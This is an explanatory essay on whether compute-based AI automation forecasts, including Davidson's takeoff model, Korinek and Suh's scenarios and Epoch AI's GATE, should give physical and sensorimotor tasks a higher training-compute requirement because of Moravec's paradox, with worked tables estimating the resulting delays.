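# Moravec's Paradox in Compute-Based Automation Models: Do Physical Tasks Need a Higher Training Requirement?

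## Training compute, task difficulty and Moravec's paradox

Compute-based automation models forecast when machines will be able to do the work that people are now paid to do. They are based on the assumption that artificial intelligence (AI) improves mainly because developers train it with more computation and better algorithms. The models assign each task in the economy an amount of training computation at which AI can perform it, then project how fast that computation will grow to estimate when AI will reach that amount. Moravec's paradox is an older observation from robotics that computers became good at arithmetic, logic and chess early, but have had great trouble with seeing, walking and handling objects, which small children do without effort. If perception and movement are unusually hard for machines, as the paradox suggests, a model that draws the requirements for plumbing and accountancy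 from the same range may predict too early a date for full automation, when machines can do every economically relevant task.

### Units of computation

A study of the brain's computing power by the funder Open Philanthropy defines a floating-point operation, or FLOP, as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI data centres, performs about 10^15 FLOP a second, or 3×10^22 in a year, according to figures in *GATE* (2025), an automation model from the research group Epoch AI. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for the language model Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP, which is what about 17,000 H100s would perform in a year at full speed. Numbers this large are easier to count in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, and three OOMs are a factor of a thousand.

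An AI system uses computation at two stages. Training compute is the total used to adjust the system's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its behaviour) until it performs well. Runtime compute is what the finished system uses each time it works. Training happens once, because developers can copy the finished parameters to any number of machines, whereas every hour of use requires more runtime compute. Up to a point, more of one can make up for less of the other. For example, a chess program plays better if it searches longer before each move. *GATE* puts the trade-off at one to two orders of magnitude (OOMs) of extra runtime compute for each OOM of training compute saved, with a ceiling of a few OOMs overall. Physical tasks probably allow less of this trade-off, since a robot whose grip is slipping on a plate has only a fraction of a second to compute.

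Algorithms improve as well, so a FLOP in 2025 achieves more than a FLOP did in 2020. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical computation by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a base year. Davidson's (2023) report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, gives the example of one FLOP with 2025 software doing the work of ten with 2020 software. The studies behind *GATE* find that the computation needed for a fixed level of accuracy halves every 9 to 16 months. At those rates, a FLOP achieves about 13 to 100 times as much after five years. A run of 5×10^26 FLOP in 2025 would then equal between 7×10^27 and 5×10^28 effective FLOP on a 2020 base, an uncertainty of nearly one OOM. The evidence comes from image recognition and language, and may not carry over to the control of robots.

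The training requirement of a task is the effective compute that a training run needs to produce an AI that can perform the task. Davidson counts a task as one AI can perform only if AI could do it "readily", meaning that organisations would find the necessary engineering and reorganisation profitable and could finish it within a year if they made it a priority. He distinguishes performing a task from automating it, which takes enough runtime compute to replace all the people who now do the work. Both conditions can be met before any employer has made the switch, so the dates mark when machines could take over, and actual replacement may come later.

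### From requirements to dates

Suppose that the economy consists of five tasks with the invented requirements in the table, that the largest training run today uses 10^27 effective FLOP, and that effective compute grows by one OOM a year. That growth rate is close to the recent one. Epoch AI finds that the physical compute behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which is 0.7 OOMs. Algorithmic progress adds another 0.2 to 0.4 OOMs a year, since it halves the compute needed for a given performance every 9 to 16 months. The wait for each task, in years, is the number of OOMs between today's largest run and the task's requirement, divided by the OOMs gained per year.

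| Task | Share of economic value | Training requirement (effective FLOP) | Year in which AI can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing interviews | 10% | 10^26 | already |
| Drafting routine contracts | 20% | 10^28 | 1 |
| Auditing a company's accounts | 30% | 10^30 | 3 |
| Planning a research programme | 15% | 10^31 | 4 |
| Replacing a corroded pipe behind a wall | 25% | 10^33 | 6 |

Full automation comes in year 6, and the pipe is the only task that determines the date. Moving the training requirement for the contracts or the audit by an OOM in either direction would not change it. If the pipe's requirement were 10^31, the same as the research programme's, full automation would come in year 4. The pace matters just as much. At 0.5 OOMs a year, about the average in a simple version of Davidson's calculation, the pipe would not be automated until year 12.

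A real economy has far more than five tasks, so the models replace the table with a requirement distribution, which is the spread of training requirements across all tasks, weighted by their economic value. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* bases each task's weight on the hours people spent on it in 2020 multiplied by their hourly earnings, as a share of all earnings. As compute grows, AI automates tasks in order from the lowest training requirement to the highest, and people do the tasks that remain.

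The economists Korinek and Suh (2024) use the same picture in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, but they rank tasks by the computation needed to carry them out, which is closer to runtime compute. They define AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can perform every task a human can. Their results depend heavily on the right-hand end of the distribution. If there is a most demanding task, the line reaches it in finite time and nothing remains that only people can do. If the tail goes on without limit, some human work always remains. The argument for a limit is that the human brain already performs all these tasks with finite computing capacity.

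The effective FLOP gap measures the width of the distribution. It is the number of OOMs between the compute at which AI starts to automate a notable share of tasks and the compute at which it can automate all of them. Davidson sets the lower mark at 20% of tasks, which he calls a fairly arbitrary choice. His best guess for the gap is four OOMs, but he considers anything from one to eight plausible. In the five-task economy, AI passes the 20% mark at 10^28 and reaches 100% at 10^33, so the gap is five OOMs and the transition lasts five years. Raising the pipe task's requirement would make the transition end later and last longer, whereas raising every requirement by the same amount would only delay it.

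Steady growth is a simplifying assumption. Crossing four orders of magnitude takes about eight years in Davidson's simple calculation but about five in his full simulation, because AI that has automated part of the research speeds up the rest.

### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, stated the paradox in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He observed that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform at an adult's level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

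*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes how researchers found that reasoning was easier to program than sight and movement. By 1965 they had programs that proved theorems, solved calculus problems and played good checkers. In the early 1970s, groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Stanford connected television cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. About twenty years later, Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized machines that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complex and unreliable. Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to refine sight and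 movement, but perhaps only a hundred thousand to refine abstract reasoning.

He also estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about level in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and the control of movement. These ratios compare machines with people, so they don't imply a difference of twelve OOMs between easy and hard tasks. Korinek and Suh point out that one arithmetic operation takes a basic computer a single FLOP, while a human brain probably uses the equivalent of billions, so a good part of the machine's million-fold lead in arithmetic comes from human inefficiency. The ratios do show that human effort is a poor guide to how difficult a task is for a machine. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in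 the 1950s but didn't match people at marking out each cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

None of this settles whether physical tasks have the highest training requirements. In stating the paradox, Moravec compared a one-year-old's skills with an adult's test scores and games of checkers, not a plumber's skills with the hardest mental work in the economy, such as running a company or doing original science. In 1991 he also listed common-sense knowledge and intuitive problem solving, neither of which is physical, among the things that computers did a million times worse than people.

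Moravec (1998) also counts both physical and non-physical tasks among the hardest for computers. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* describes a "landscape of human competence" that advancing computer performance slowly floods, an image later forecasters borrowed. Arithmetic and rote memorization are in the lowlands, and theorem proving and chess are in the foothills. The high peaks are locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, the last of which requires little strength or dexterity. The water had reached the foothills by the time Moravec wrote, and he expected it to cover the peaks within another half century, by about 2048.

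Davidson turned this landscape into a distribution in which the area of each piece of ground is proportional to the task's economic value in 2020, and the water level is effective training compute. The effective FLOP gap is the rise in water level needed to go from covering a fifth of the land to covering all of it.

In Moravec's landscape metaphor, the rising water is the speed of the computer that runs the program, so the peaks are tasks that need a lot of runtime compute. Their heights cannot simply serve as training requirements, because a task can take little compute to run and a lot to learn, or the reverse. Moravec anticipated this distinction. He expected large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as anything that fits in a robot, to do the learning and pass the results to many modest machines.

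### What makes a task physical

Forecasters call a task "physical" for at least three different reasons, two of which apply to a plumber's job. Davidson counts any part of a job done by the human brain as cognitive. For a plumber, this computation includes processing sights and sounds, choosing a plan and deciding "what specific actions to take second by second". A sensorimotor task is one that is difficult because it requires perceiving the physical world and controlling movement in it.

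The *Takeoff speeds report* notes that without robotics, AI can take over cognitive work but not physical labour. A machine that fully replaces a plumber also needs hands, joints, motors and a power supply, at a price that competes with wages. When Moravec wrote in 1991, human-sized mobile robots weighed hundreds of pounds, and batteries made up about a third of the weight. A larger training run can make batteries lighter only indirectly, if the resulting AI helps engineers design better ones, and factories would still have to build the machines in quantity.

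In the remaining sense, a task is physical merely because it is done on site. Erdil points out that teachers and pharmacists generally work in person, though their jobs make no complex demands on perception or movement. Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons need much more dexterity, and he expects their jobs to take longer to automate. Teachers may work in the classroom because the law requires it, because parents want it, or because thirty children are hard to supervise remotely. Korinek and Suh allow for similar cases at the extreme, where a society keeps priests and judges human even though machines could do the work. It would be a mistake to give such jobs a high training requirement just because they are done in a particular place.

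Only the computation needed for perception and control is clearly a matter of training compute. Even that depends partly on hardware, since a clumsy robot hand with poor sensors makes control harder, and better control can make up for some of the hand's defects. Davidson lists the omission of data and training environments as a limitation of his framework. If a task were slow to automate because there were few recordings of skilled people doing it, the framework would wrongly treat it as needing more compute.

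The published estimates were not designed around these distinctions. Davidson's best guess is that training AI to perform all cognitive tasks would take 10^36 effective FLOP on a 2020 base. He started from the median of 10^35 in Bio Anchors, an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra on AI capable of transforming the economy, and added one order of magnitude because AI that can do every cognitive task is harder to develop. By his definition, the figure covers the cognitive part of physical jobs such as plumbing, but he made no separate allowance for dexterity. *GATE* does not distinguish manual from cognitive tasks either. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), which extends an economic growth model, instead assumes that physical tasks need far more compute. In the limiting case they need an infinite amount, so people always continue to do them.

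The disputed quantity is the extra physical requirement, k, which lies somewhere between zero and infinity. It is the number of OOMs by which the training requirement of sensorimotor tasks exceeds that of the hardest cognitive tasks. In the five-task economy, k is two, and it delays full automation by two years. If the hardest tasks in the real economy are also physical, the date of full automation depends on a training requirement that forecasters estimated for cognitive work. The open questions are how far they should raise that estimate and how many years this would add.

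## Where physical tasks sit in the published models

None of the three main compute-based models gives sensorimotor tasks their own training requirement. Each has a single scale of difficulty, and AI that reaches the top can do every task in the model, including the sensorimotor control that plumbing requires. Plumbing therefore cannot delay full automation beyond the date the model gives, however hard robotics turns out to be. The extension of Restrepo's growth model is an exception because it can include physical tasks that AI will never be able to do.

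| Model | Work on the scale | Control of movement | Robot bodies | AI can do 100% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Everything the human brain does at work | Counts as cognitive | Presumably part of capital | 10^36 effective FLOP, 2020 algorithms |
| Korinek and Suh | All human work in principle, cognitive tasks in the baseline | Same scale as other work | Part of capital | A ceiling that AI reaches in 5 or 20 years, or never |
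| *GATE* | All labour tasks | Same scale as other work | Part of capital | 10^36.5 effective FLOP, 2025 algorithms |

### Movement as cognitive work

Davidson's simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, runs in small time steps. At each step it calculates the effective compute of the largest training run, converts that into the share of cognitive tasks AI can perform, and uses the result to work out how fast research and spending grow in the next step. In his best-guess scenario, AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks at 10^32 effective FLOP and all of them at 10^36. Both figures assume 2020 algorithms, by which Davidson means what experts in 2020 could have achieved after two to five years of experimenting with that much compute.

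The *Takeoff speeds report* counts as cognitive anything the human brain does, plus any task that someone could in principle do remotely. The remote-work criterion alone would include accountancy and exclude most plumbing. Because the brain's part of every job also counts, the tasks that AI masters by 10^36 include sensorimotor control. Davidson also treats driving as cognitive. He thinks 5% of tasks would be too low a threshold for the start of the transition, because a few isolated successes, such as automating driving, could be enough to reach it.

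The model weights tasks by pay, and plumbers think throughout their paid hours, so most of a manual worker's wage could count as pay for cognitive work. Davidson notices this problem when he values the automation of 20% of tasks at about $10 trillion a year. World output is about $100 trillion, half of it goes to labour, and 20% of that half is $10 trillion. He says this is a bit high because many tasks include some physical labour, though all of them include some thinking.

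The model assigns a fixed fraction of tasks to capital, meaning machines and equipment, and neither people nor AI can do these tasks. A robot's body would presumably count as capital. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives the example of building a house, which needs physical inputs that no amount of thinking can replace. If the world had unlimited AI able to do all cognitive tasks but no additional capital, output would rise only about fourfold by the report's estimate, or sixfold by the estimate in Davidson's summary.

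In this model, a shortage of robots would lower output and have at most an indirect effect on the date of full automation. That date is the first year in which AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks, and Davidson's median estimate for it is 2043. The milestone doesn't require anyone to have built the robots, so in that year AI might be able to work out exactly how to replace a corroded pipe while people still replaced nearly all of them.

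Human physical labor has no clear place in this model. In the model, when AI takes over a task, the people who used to do it move to tasks that AI can't yet do, which raises output. This makes sense for a bookkeeper, but even if AI can do a plumber's thinking, the plumber still has to do the physical work until a robot can. The model therefore moves manual workers to other tasks too early.

The range from 10^32 to 10^36 also covers more kinds of task than the evidence behind it. Davidson compares the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose training runs differed by a factor of about 300, and guesses that two more improvements of that size, or about five OOMs, might take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them. He notes that language models seem likely to solve some benchmarks about four OOMs of compute earlier than others. He also extrapolates from a correlation between brain size and IQ, in which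 a 10% larger brain goes with about five extra points, and gets a gap of one or two OOMs. None of these comparisons involves balance, grip or any other movement skill. They are reasonable evidence about how mental tasks differ in difficulty, but they give little indication of whether plumbing belongs at 10^33 or 10^39.

A modeller could give physical tasks a higher training requirement than other tasks without building a new kind of model. Davidson already varies the requirement by type of work, setting it slightly lower for research on AI hardware and software than for the general economy. By the time AI can automate 20% of all tasks, it might have automated 40% of the tasks in that research.

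### One scale of complexity

Korinek and Suh define a task's complexity, i, as the computation a machine needs to carry it out. Φ(i) is the share of tasks with complexity i or less. The automation index, I, is the highest task complexity that machines can handle, and it grows exponentially at rate g. The scenarios differ mainly in the shape of Φ.

In the unbounded case, Φ(i) = 1 − i^(−λ), where a smaller λ means a thicker tail of very complex tasks. The share of tasks that only people can do never reaches zero, but it shrinks at a rate of λ times g, which Korinek and Suh set at 1% a year. At that rate, the share takes about 70 years to halve, from 39% at the start of their simulation to a little under 20%.

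In the bounded case there is a most complex task, at I^max, and Φ(i) = log i / log I^max, so every order of magnitude of complexity contains the same share of tasks. Korinek and Suh chose I^max so that the index would reach it after 20 years in one scenario and after 5 in the other, because the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had said in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) also presents the two dates as the ends of Hinton's range. The date of full automation is therefore an assumption. The scenarios show what would happen to wages and output if it were right, but they don't predict when machines will be able to do physical work.

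A fourth scenario is closer to what Moravec's paradox suggests. AI automates a large share of tasks within a few years, perhaps because it is good at cognitive jobs, and a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse at first because so many people compete for the remaining work. After about nine years, businesses have built up enough capital for labour to become scarce again, and wages start to rise. However, Korinek and Suh's examples of the remaining tasks are ones that people keep for legal or cultural reasons, rather than physical jobs such as plumbing, nursing and construction. The tail also has no end. If sensorimotor tasks need, say, three OOMs more compute than the hardest mental work, there would be a long wait followed by full automation, and none of the four scenarios follows that pattern.

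Korinek and Suh use moving a two-legged body over uneven ground as their example of a task that is effortless for people but takes machines a lot of computation. In a footnote, they cite Moravec's paradox as a sign that computational complexity greatly constrains the automation of physical tasks, and they promise an extension that separates cognitive from physical work. That extension is a few sentences in a discussion of workers' skills, where they suggest that one could draw a separate distribution of complexity for each type of worker, such as those in routine cognitive jobs. They predict that advances in robotics will probably expose non-routine manual jobs to the current wave of AI in much the same way as cognitive jobs. But the model they then build ranks workers by a single level of skill.

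The paper's definition of AGI also changes, from every human task in its abstract to all cognitive tasks in its introduction, and its baseline model focuses on cognitive tasks too. Full automation in the 20-year scenario includes plumbing under the broader definition but may not under the narrower one.

Other extensions in the paper show that separating the two would take only small changes to the model. Korinek and Suh give research its own distribution of complexity, since it may involve harder computation than the production of goods. They give another distribution to the tasks that society chooses to automate, which can lag behind what is technically possible. They also consider capital that is useful for only one task and that nobody can build up until machines can do that task. In that version, people keep doing newly automatable work until there is enough of the right equipment. Korinek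 and Suh have computer chips in mind, but the reasoning fits robots at least as well, because a machine that picks strawberries can't fix boilers. In their baseline, by contrast, capital can move to any task immediately, so an economy that learns how to automate plumbing already has, in effect, the robots to do it.

### GATE's automation function

*GATE* states the link between compute and automation as an explicit formula, so it is possible to see exactly where physical tasks would have to go. Four quantities determine f(C), the share of tasks that AI can perform:

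- C is the effective compute of the largest training run, with an upward adjustment if the finished system uses extra runtime compute.
- f_init is the share of tasks that AI can already perform at the start of the simulation.
- T is the effective compute at which AI can perform essentially all tasks.
- Δ is the FLOP gap, the number of OOMs between the point where the share begins to rise and T.

| Effective compute | Share of tasks, f(C) |
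|---|---|
| C at or below T/10^Δ | f_init |
| C between T/10^Δ and T | f_init + (1 − f_init) × (log C − log T + Δ) / Δ |
| C above T | 1 |

The logarithms are base ten. Plotted against compute in OOMs, the function is flat, then rises in a straight line, then is flat again at 100%.

The default for T is 10^36.5, within a range from 10^33 to 10^41. The paper calls f_init a latent variable and sets its default to 10%, partly because spending on compute had grown to about 0.1% of world output by the 2000s, which implies roughly that much automation in the rest of the model. Users set Δ indirectly, as a fraction of the distance between today's largest training run and T, with a default of 0.55. With a largest run of 5×10^25 at the start of 2025, the distance is 10.8 OOMs, so Δ is about 5.9 and automation begins to rise at about 10^30.6. The paper describes the evidence for this fraction as weak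 and allows anything from 0.4 to 0.8.

Each OOM beyond 10^30.6 then adds about 15 percentage points:

| Effective compute (2025 algorithms) | Share of tasks AI can perform |
|---|---|
| 10^30.6 or less | 10% |
| 10^32 | 32% |
| 10^33 | 47% |
| 10^34 | 62% |
| 10^35 | 77% |
| 10^36 | 92% |
| 10^36.5 | 100% |

Suppose that a quarter of all tasks are sensorimotor and that every one of them is harder than every mental task. Their training requirements would then fill the top quarter of the range, from about 10^34.9 to 10^36.5, so tasks as different as stacking boxes and heart surgery would have to fit within 1.6 orders of magnitude.

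The formula has no setting for k, and raising T to give physical tasks more room affects the whole line. If T goes up by three OOMs to 10^39.5 and the gap fraction stays at 0.55, automation begins to rise at 10^31.9 instead of 10^30.6. The task in the middle of the ranking, which could well be an office task, goes from 10^33.2 to 10^35.3, so a user who raises T to make plumbing harder also makes office work harder by about two OOMs.

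The paper says its framework can accommodate any function from compute to automation, so the limitation is in the formula. A user could change the code to replace the straight line with a curve that levels off after the mental tasks and climbs again at the physical ones, and the rest of the model would still work.

### Runtime costs and longer thinking

In *GATE*, tasks that are harder to train AI for also take more compute to run. Replacing one worker takes at least 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest task and 10^24 for the hardest. The figure of 10^24, equivalent to about 30 H100 chips running all year, starts from an estimate of the human brain's computation and adds one or two OOMs because the brain is so efficient. The figure of 10^15 is based on recognizing printed characters, at about a million FLOP per character and 20 characters a second.

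The task with the lowest training requirement in *GATE* is reading print, a perception task, although Moravec's paradox leads one to expect such tasks to have high requirements. The paradox is about seeing in a cluttered and changing world, and some narrow perception problems turned out to be very easy. A modeller who added a fixed number of OOMs to every task that involves seeing or moving would overestimate the training those problems require.

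The compute needed to learn physical work also probably doesn't rise in step with the compute needed to perform it. A skill may take an enormous amount of practice to learn but little computation to perform, or a robot may need fast vision all day for a job that was fairly easy to learn. *GATE* can't represent either case because it uses a single scale for both requirements.

Both *GATE* and Davidson's model let a system make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer, and this is where treating all tasks alike matters most. Davidson estimates that longer thinking could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three OOMs, or possibly more. He cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and choosing the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. In *GATE*'s default settings, replacing one OOM of training takes two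 OOMs of runtime compute, up to a limit of five. The largest possible saving is therefore 2.5 OOMs, so a training run of 10^34 FLOP could be enough for every task in the economy. With that run, replacing one worker at the hardest task would take 10^29 FLOP a year, or about three million H100s with 2025 software.

A program can discard 99 wrong answers to a maths problem and lose only the electricity, whereas a robot that tries 100 ways of lifting a wet plate will break some plates, unless it can first practise in an accurate simulation. Some physical work does leave room for thought, such as planning the order in which to take a boiler apart, but the movements themselves mostly do not. If mental tasks get the whole reduction and sensorimotor tasks get none of it, two kinds of task that started with the same requirement end up one to three OOMs apart in Davidson's model and 2.5 apart in *GATE*.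 This would be a positive k that follows from the models' own assumptions, without relying on evolution or the record of robotics.

### Why GATE leaves out manual work

*GATE* says in its list of limitations that the difference between cognitive and manual tasks is "likely to be particularly consequential", because AI has so far made slower progress in the physical world and because the relation between compute and useful work may be different for robots than for software. Elsewhere the paper warns that data could be especially costly to gather for tasks that depend on a body or on physical experiments, and that leaving data out of the model could make its dates too early.

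The distinction is missing for practical reasons. Adding another kind of task would further slow a model that is already hard to solve. It would also be highly speculative, according to the paper, because nobody has good measurements of how much physical tasks are worth relative to others or of the key quantities in the production of robot labour.

The concern about added computation is fair, since *GATE* must compute the best investment path over many decades while its users wait. The concern about speculation is weaker. *GATE* already includes a default for T with a range of eight OOMs, and calls that parameter highly uncertain. Leaving out k is also a guess, because it amounts to setting k to zero, and the paper's remarks about slow progress in robotics suggest that zero is too low. A default of zero with a range of several OOMs would have been no more speculative than the treatment of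 T.

Epoch AI states in its documentation that *GATE*'s outputs are conditional on the model's assumptions and are not the organisation's forecasts. It recommends *GATE* for studying the general dynamics of automation and describes the quantitative predictions as much more uncertain and unreliable. Those predictions include the date of full automation, which depends directly on T.

### Where the 10^36 figure comes from

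Davidson's 10^36 and *GATE*'s 10^36.5 both come from Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report, so their similarity is no evidence that either is right. The report based its estimates on comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. Davidson raised its median by one order of magnitude, while *GATE* took 10^36.5 from the report as a rough central estimate and based its range of 10^33 to 10^41 on the report's distribution.

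They also use different base years. Davidson counts effective compute relative to 2020 algorithms, as Bio Anchors did. *GATE* sets algorithmic efficiency to one at the start of 2025, but its explanation of the default for T doesn't mention converting from the older base. If the compute needed for a task halves about once a year, as *GATE* estimates, five years of progress is a factor of 32, or 1.5 OOMs, so 10^36.5 in 2020 terms should have become about 10^35 in 2025 terms. *GATE*'s requirement may therefore be 1.5 OOMs higher than its source supports. This excess would be accidental and would apply to office work as much as to plumbing, so it is not an allowance for robotics.

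The original estimate was for transformative AI, which is defined by its level of impact rather than by a list of tasks. The *Takeoff speeds report* defines a transformative impact as a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, such as a tenfold rise in the rate of economic growth. AI might achieve that by doing research, writing software and running companies, while people kept laying bricks under its direction. The estimate therefore doesn't need to include the compute for laying bricks.

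The one OOM that Davidson added therefore has to cover everything transformative AI might leave undone, from the hardest science to repairing old pipes, and he doesn't divide it among these tasks.

A requirement of 10^36 may also be high enough for movement, or even too high. A comparison with the brain includes the parts that handle vision and movement as well as those that reason. Training compute also depends on what Bio Anchors calls the horizon length, which is how long a system has to think or act for each piece of training data. It can be a few seconds for some tasks and months for others, and longer horizons need far more compute. According to Davidson, the difference between a ten-second horizon and a one-month horizon is about five OOMs. A robot can get feedback within seconds on whether it has dropped a plate, whereas the head of a research programme may wait months to learn whether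 a plan was any good. On this reasoning, long mental projects would need the most training compute, and many sensorimotor tasks would need much less. This would make k negative, and physical work would not affect the date of full automation.

The horizon argument depends on robots being able to collect enough short pieces of experience. Davidson's model assumes they can, because it leaves out data. The argument also applies better to single movements than to a whole day on a building site. Still, it shows that one can't add a physical requirement on top of 10^36 without asking what made that number so large.

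### Forecasts that cover only mental or remote work

A forecaster can avoid the problem by predicting only when AI will be able to do mental work. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that discussions of AGI usually concern cognitive abilities and leave aside bodies and actuators (the motors and other parts that produce movement). A date for AGI in this sense may be sound, but it doesn't predict when machines will be able to do physical jobs such as plumbing.

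A forecast limited to remote work is less precise than it seems, because the boundary of remote work is hard to draw. People already operate factories, drive cars, direct air traffic and perform surgery from a distance, and the essay argues that AGI with suitable actuators could do the same. Surgery through a remote-controlled robot counts as remote work and surgery at the bedside doesn't, although the two demand nearly the same perception and control. If the forecast includes robotic surgery, it covers some of the hardest sensorimotor tasks in the economy. If it excludes all work with remote-controlled machines, it is a forecast of desk work, and full automation could happen no earlier than the date it gives.

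## Ways of giving physical tasks their own requirement, and the dates that follow

To turn a forecast about cognitive work into a date for full automation, a modeller needs a rule for when AI will be able to do sensorimotor tasks. The table gives five such rules. In the formulas, c is the effective compute of today's largest training run as a power of ten (27 for a run of 10^27 FLOP), r is its yearly growth in OOMs, and T is the training requirement of the hardest cognitive task. For robot training, c_R and r_R replace c and r. The formulas also use d for today's stock of robot data, r_D for its yearly growth, and D for the stock needed, all in powers of ten.

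| Option | AI can do the hardest sensorimotor task when | Years until full automation |
|---|---|---|
| One distribution for all tasks | compute reaches T | (T − c) / r |
| Same clock, higher requirement | compute reaches T + k | (T + k − c) / r |
| Separate clock | robot compute reaches T + k | the larger of (T − c) / r and (T + k − c_R) / r_R |
| No finite requirement | never | no date |
| Compute plus data | compute reaches T + k and data reaches D | the larger of (T + k − c) / r and (D − d) / r_D |

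Suppose the hardest mental task is nine OOMs beyond today's largest training run and effective compute grows by 1.2 OOMs a year. If a single distribution of training requirements covers all tasks, as in the published models, full automation comes in 7.5 years. If physical tasks need three more OOMs and effective compute grows at the same rate, it comes in 10 years.

The second option needs only a small change to an existing model. If F(C) is the share of tasks that AI can do at compute C, and a fraction p of tasks are sensorimotor, the new share is

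f(C) = (1 − p) × F(C) + p × F(C / 10^k).

Mental tasks keep their old requirements, and the requirement for each physical task rises by k OOMs. The weakness is that k is the same for every physical task, so the requirement for stacking boxes rises as much as the one for heart surgery.

### A separate clock for robots

The first two options assume that the largest training run in the world is relevant to robots. If robot developers train their own systems with their own money, their runs may be much smaller. If those runs are three OOMs behind the frontier in the example above, and k is three, robot compute has to rise by 15 OOMs. That takes 12.5 years at 1.2 OOMs a year. At 2 OOMs a year it takes 7.5 years, and physical tasks no longer delay full automation.

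Growth that fast is possible for a while because a small budget is easier to multiply than a large one. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A robotics company with enough money could therefore enlarge its training runs by renting existing chips, without waiting for new ones.

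Better algorithms may help robots less than they help language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains depend on the size of the training run. An earlier study estimated ten years of algorithmic progress in language models at a factor of 22,000 (0.43 OOMs a year), but for runs of only 10^16 FLOP the factor could be as low as 20 (0.13 OOMs a year). Most of the measured gain came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which helps more as runs get larger. Modern robot runs are well above 10^16 FLOP, so their disadvantage should be smaller, but a modeller who gives robots a smaller compute budget should also consider giving them slower algorithmic progress.

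Better training data is another reason to give physical tasks their own requirement. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho argues that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from cleaner and more targeted training data. A better collection of maths problems reduces the compute needed to train a language model, but it probably does little for a robot that has to thread a pipe.

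### Infinite requirements and missing data

Under the fourth option, no amount of training compute is enough for some tasks. The share of tasks that AI can do then levels off below 100%, and full automation never happens. A forecaster who gives this a 10% probability can still report a median date for full automation, but not a meaningful average date.

A finite requirement can have the same effect if it is high enough. By default, *GATE* limits the world's chips to 2×10^38 FLOP a year, because of the heat they give off, and limits algorithms to 10^4 times their 2025 efficiency. A year-long run on every chip in the world would then reach about 10^42.3 effective FLOP. Since the default requirement for all tasks is 10^36.5, a k of seven would put the hardest physical task at 10^43.5, which is out of reach. A k of three would put it at 10^39.5, which is possible, but even at the lowest price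 for computing that the model permits, the run would occupy about $3 trillion worth of chips for a year.

The fifth option adds data as a second input, alongside compute. If robots need 10,000 times as much data as developers have today, and the amount they have doubles every year, collecting it takes about 13 years. Faster growth in compute would not bring the date forward.

That calculation treats compute and data as separate requirements. Davidson suggests instead that a fuller framework could have a "FLOP-data gap", which developers could close with more of either. If one OOM of data were worth one OOM of compute, the same yearly doubling of data would raise the speed in the example from 1.2 to 1.5 OOMs a year, and the 12 OOMs to the hardest physical task would take 8 years instead of 10. Adding data to the model delays full automation in the first version and speeds it up in the second,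 so a modeller has to decide how far the two inputs can replace each other. Davidson also points out that high-quality data, unlike compute, is not already doubling every one to three years.

### How many years an OOM costs

On a shared clock, the delay from an extra physical requirement is simply

delay in years = k / r.

Choosing r is the hard part. The contribution of physical compute is fairly well measured. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still puts it at fivefold, or 0.7 OOMs, a year, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold.

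Algorithmic progress is much less certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two- to sixfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, collects three estimates between three- and fourfold and notes that they agree well. One of them, however, comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025), which studied the cost of running models rather than training them. Ho's best guess is higher, at tenfold a year, because he tries to include the training that developers do after a model has learned from its main body of text. His 80% interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold.

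Physical compute contributes 0.7 OOMs a year. Threefold progress adds 0.5 to that and tenfold progress adds 1, so the current rate is about 1.2 to 1.7 OOMs a year. The table also includes Davidson's human-only average of 0.5 and the growth of physical compute alone.

| Extra physical requirement (k) | 0.5 OOMs a year | 0.7 (physical compute only) | 1.2 (algorithms improve threefold) | 1.7 (algorithms improve tenfold) |
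|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 2 years | 1.4 years | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
| 3 OOMs | 6 years | 4.3 years | 2.5 years | 1.8 years |
| 7 OOMs | 14 years | 10 years | 5.8 years | 4.1 years |

At current rates of growth in effective compute, even seven extra OOMs add only four to six years. But the delay depends on how fast effective compute grows after AI has mastered the hardest mental task. That may be years from now, and there are good reasons to expect growth in physical compute to slow before then.

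Part of that growth has come from longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, and that runs of more than about nine months are probably not worthwhile, a limit developers may reach around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold, or 0.55 OOMs a year.

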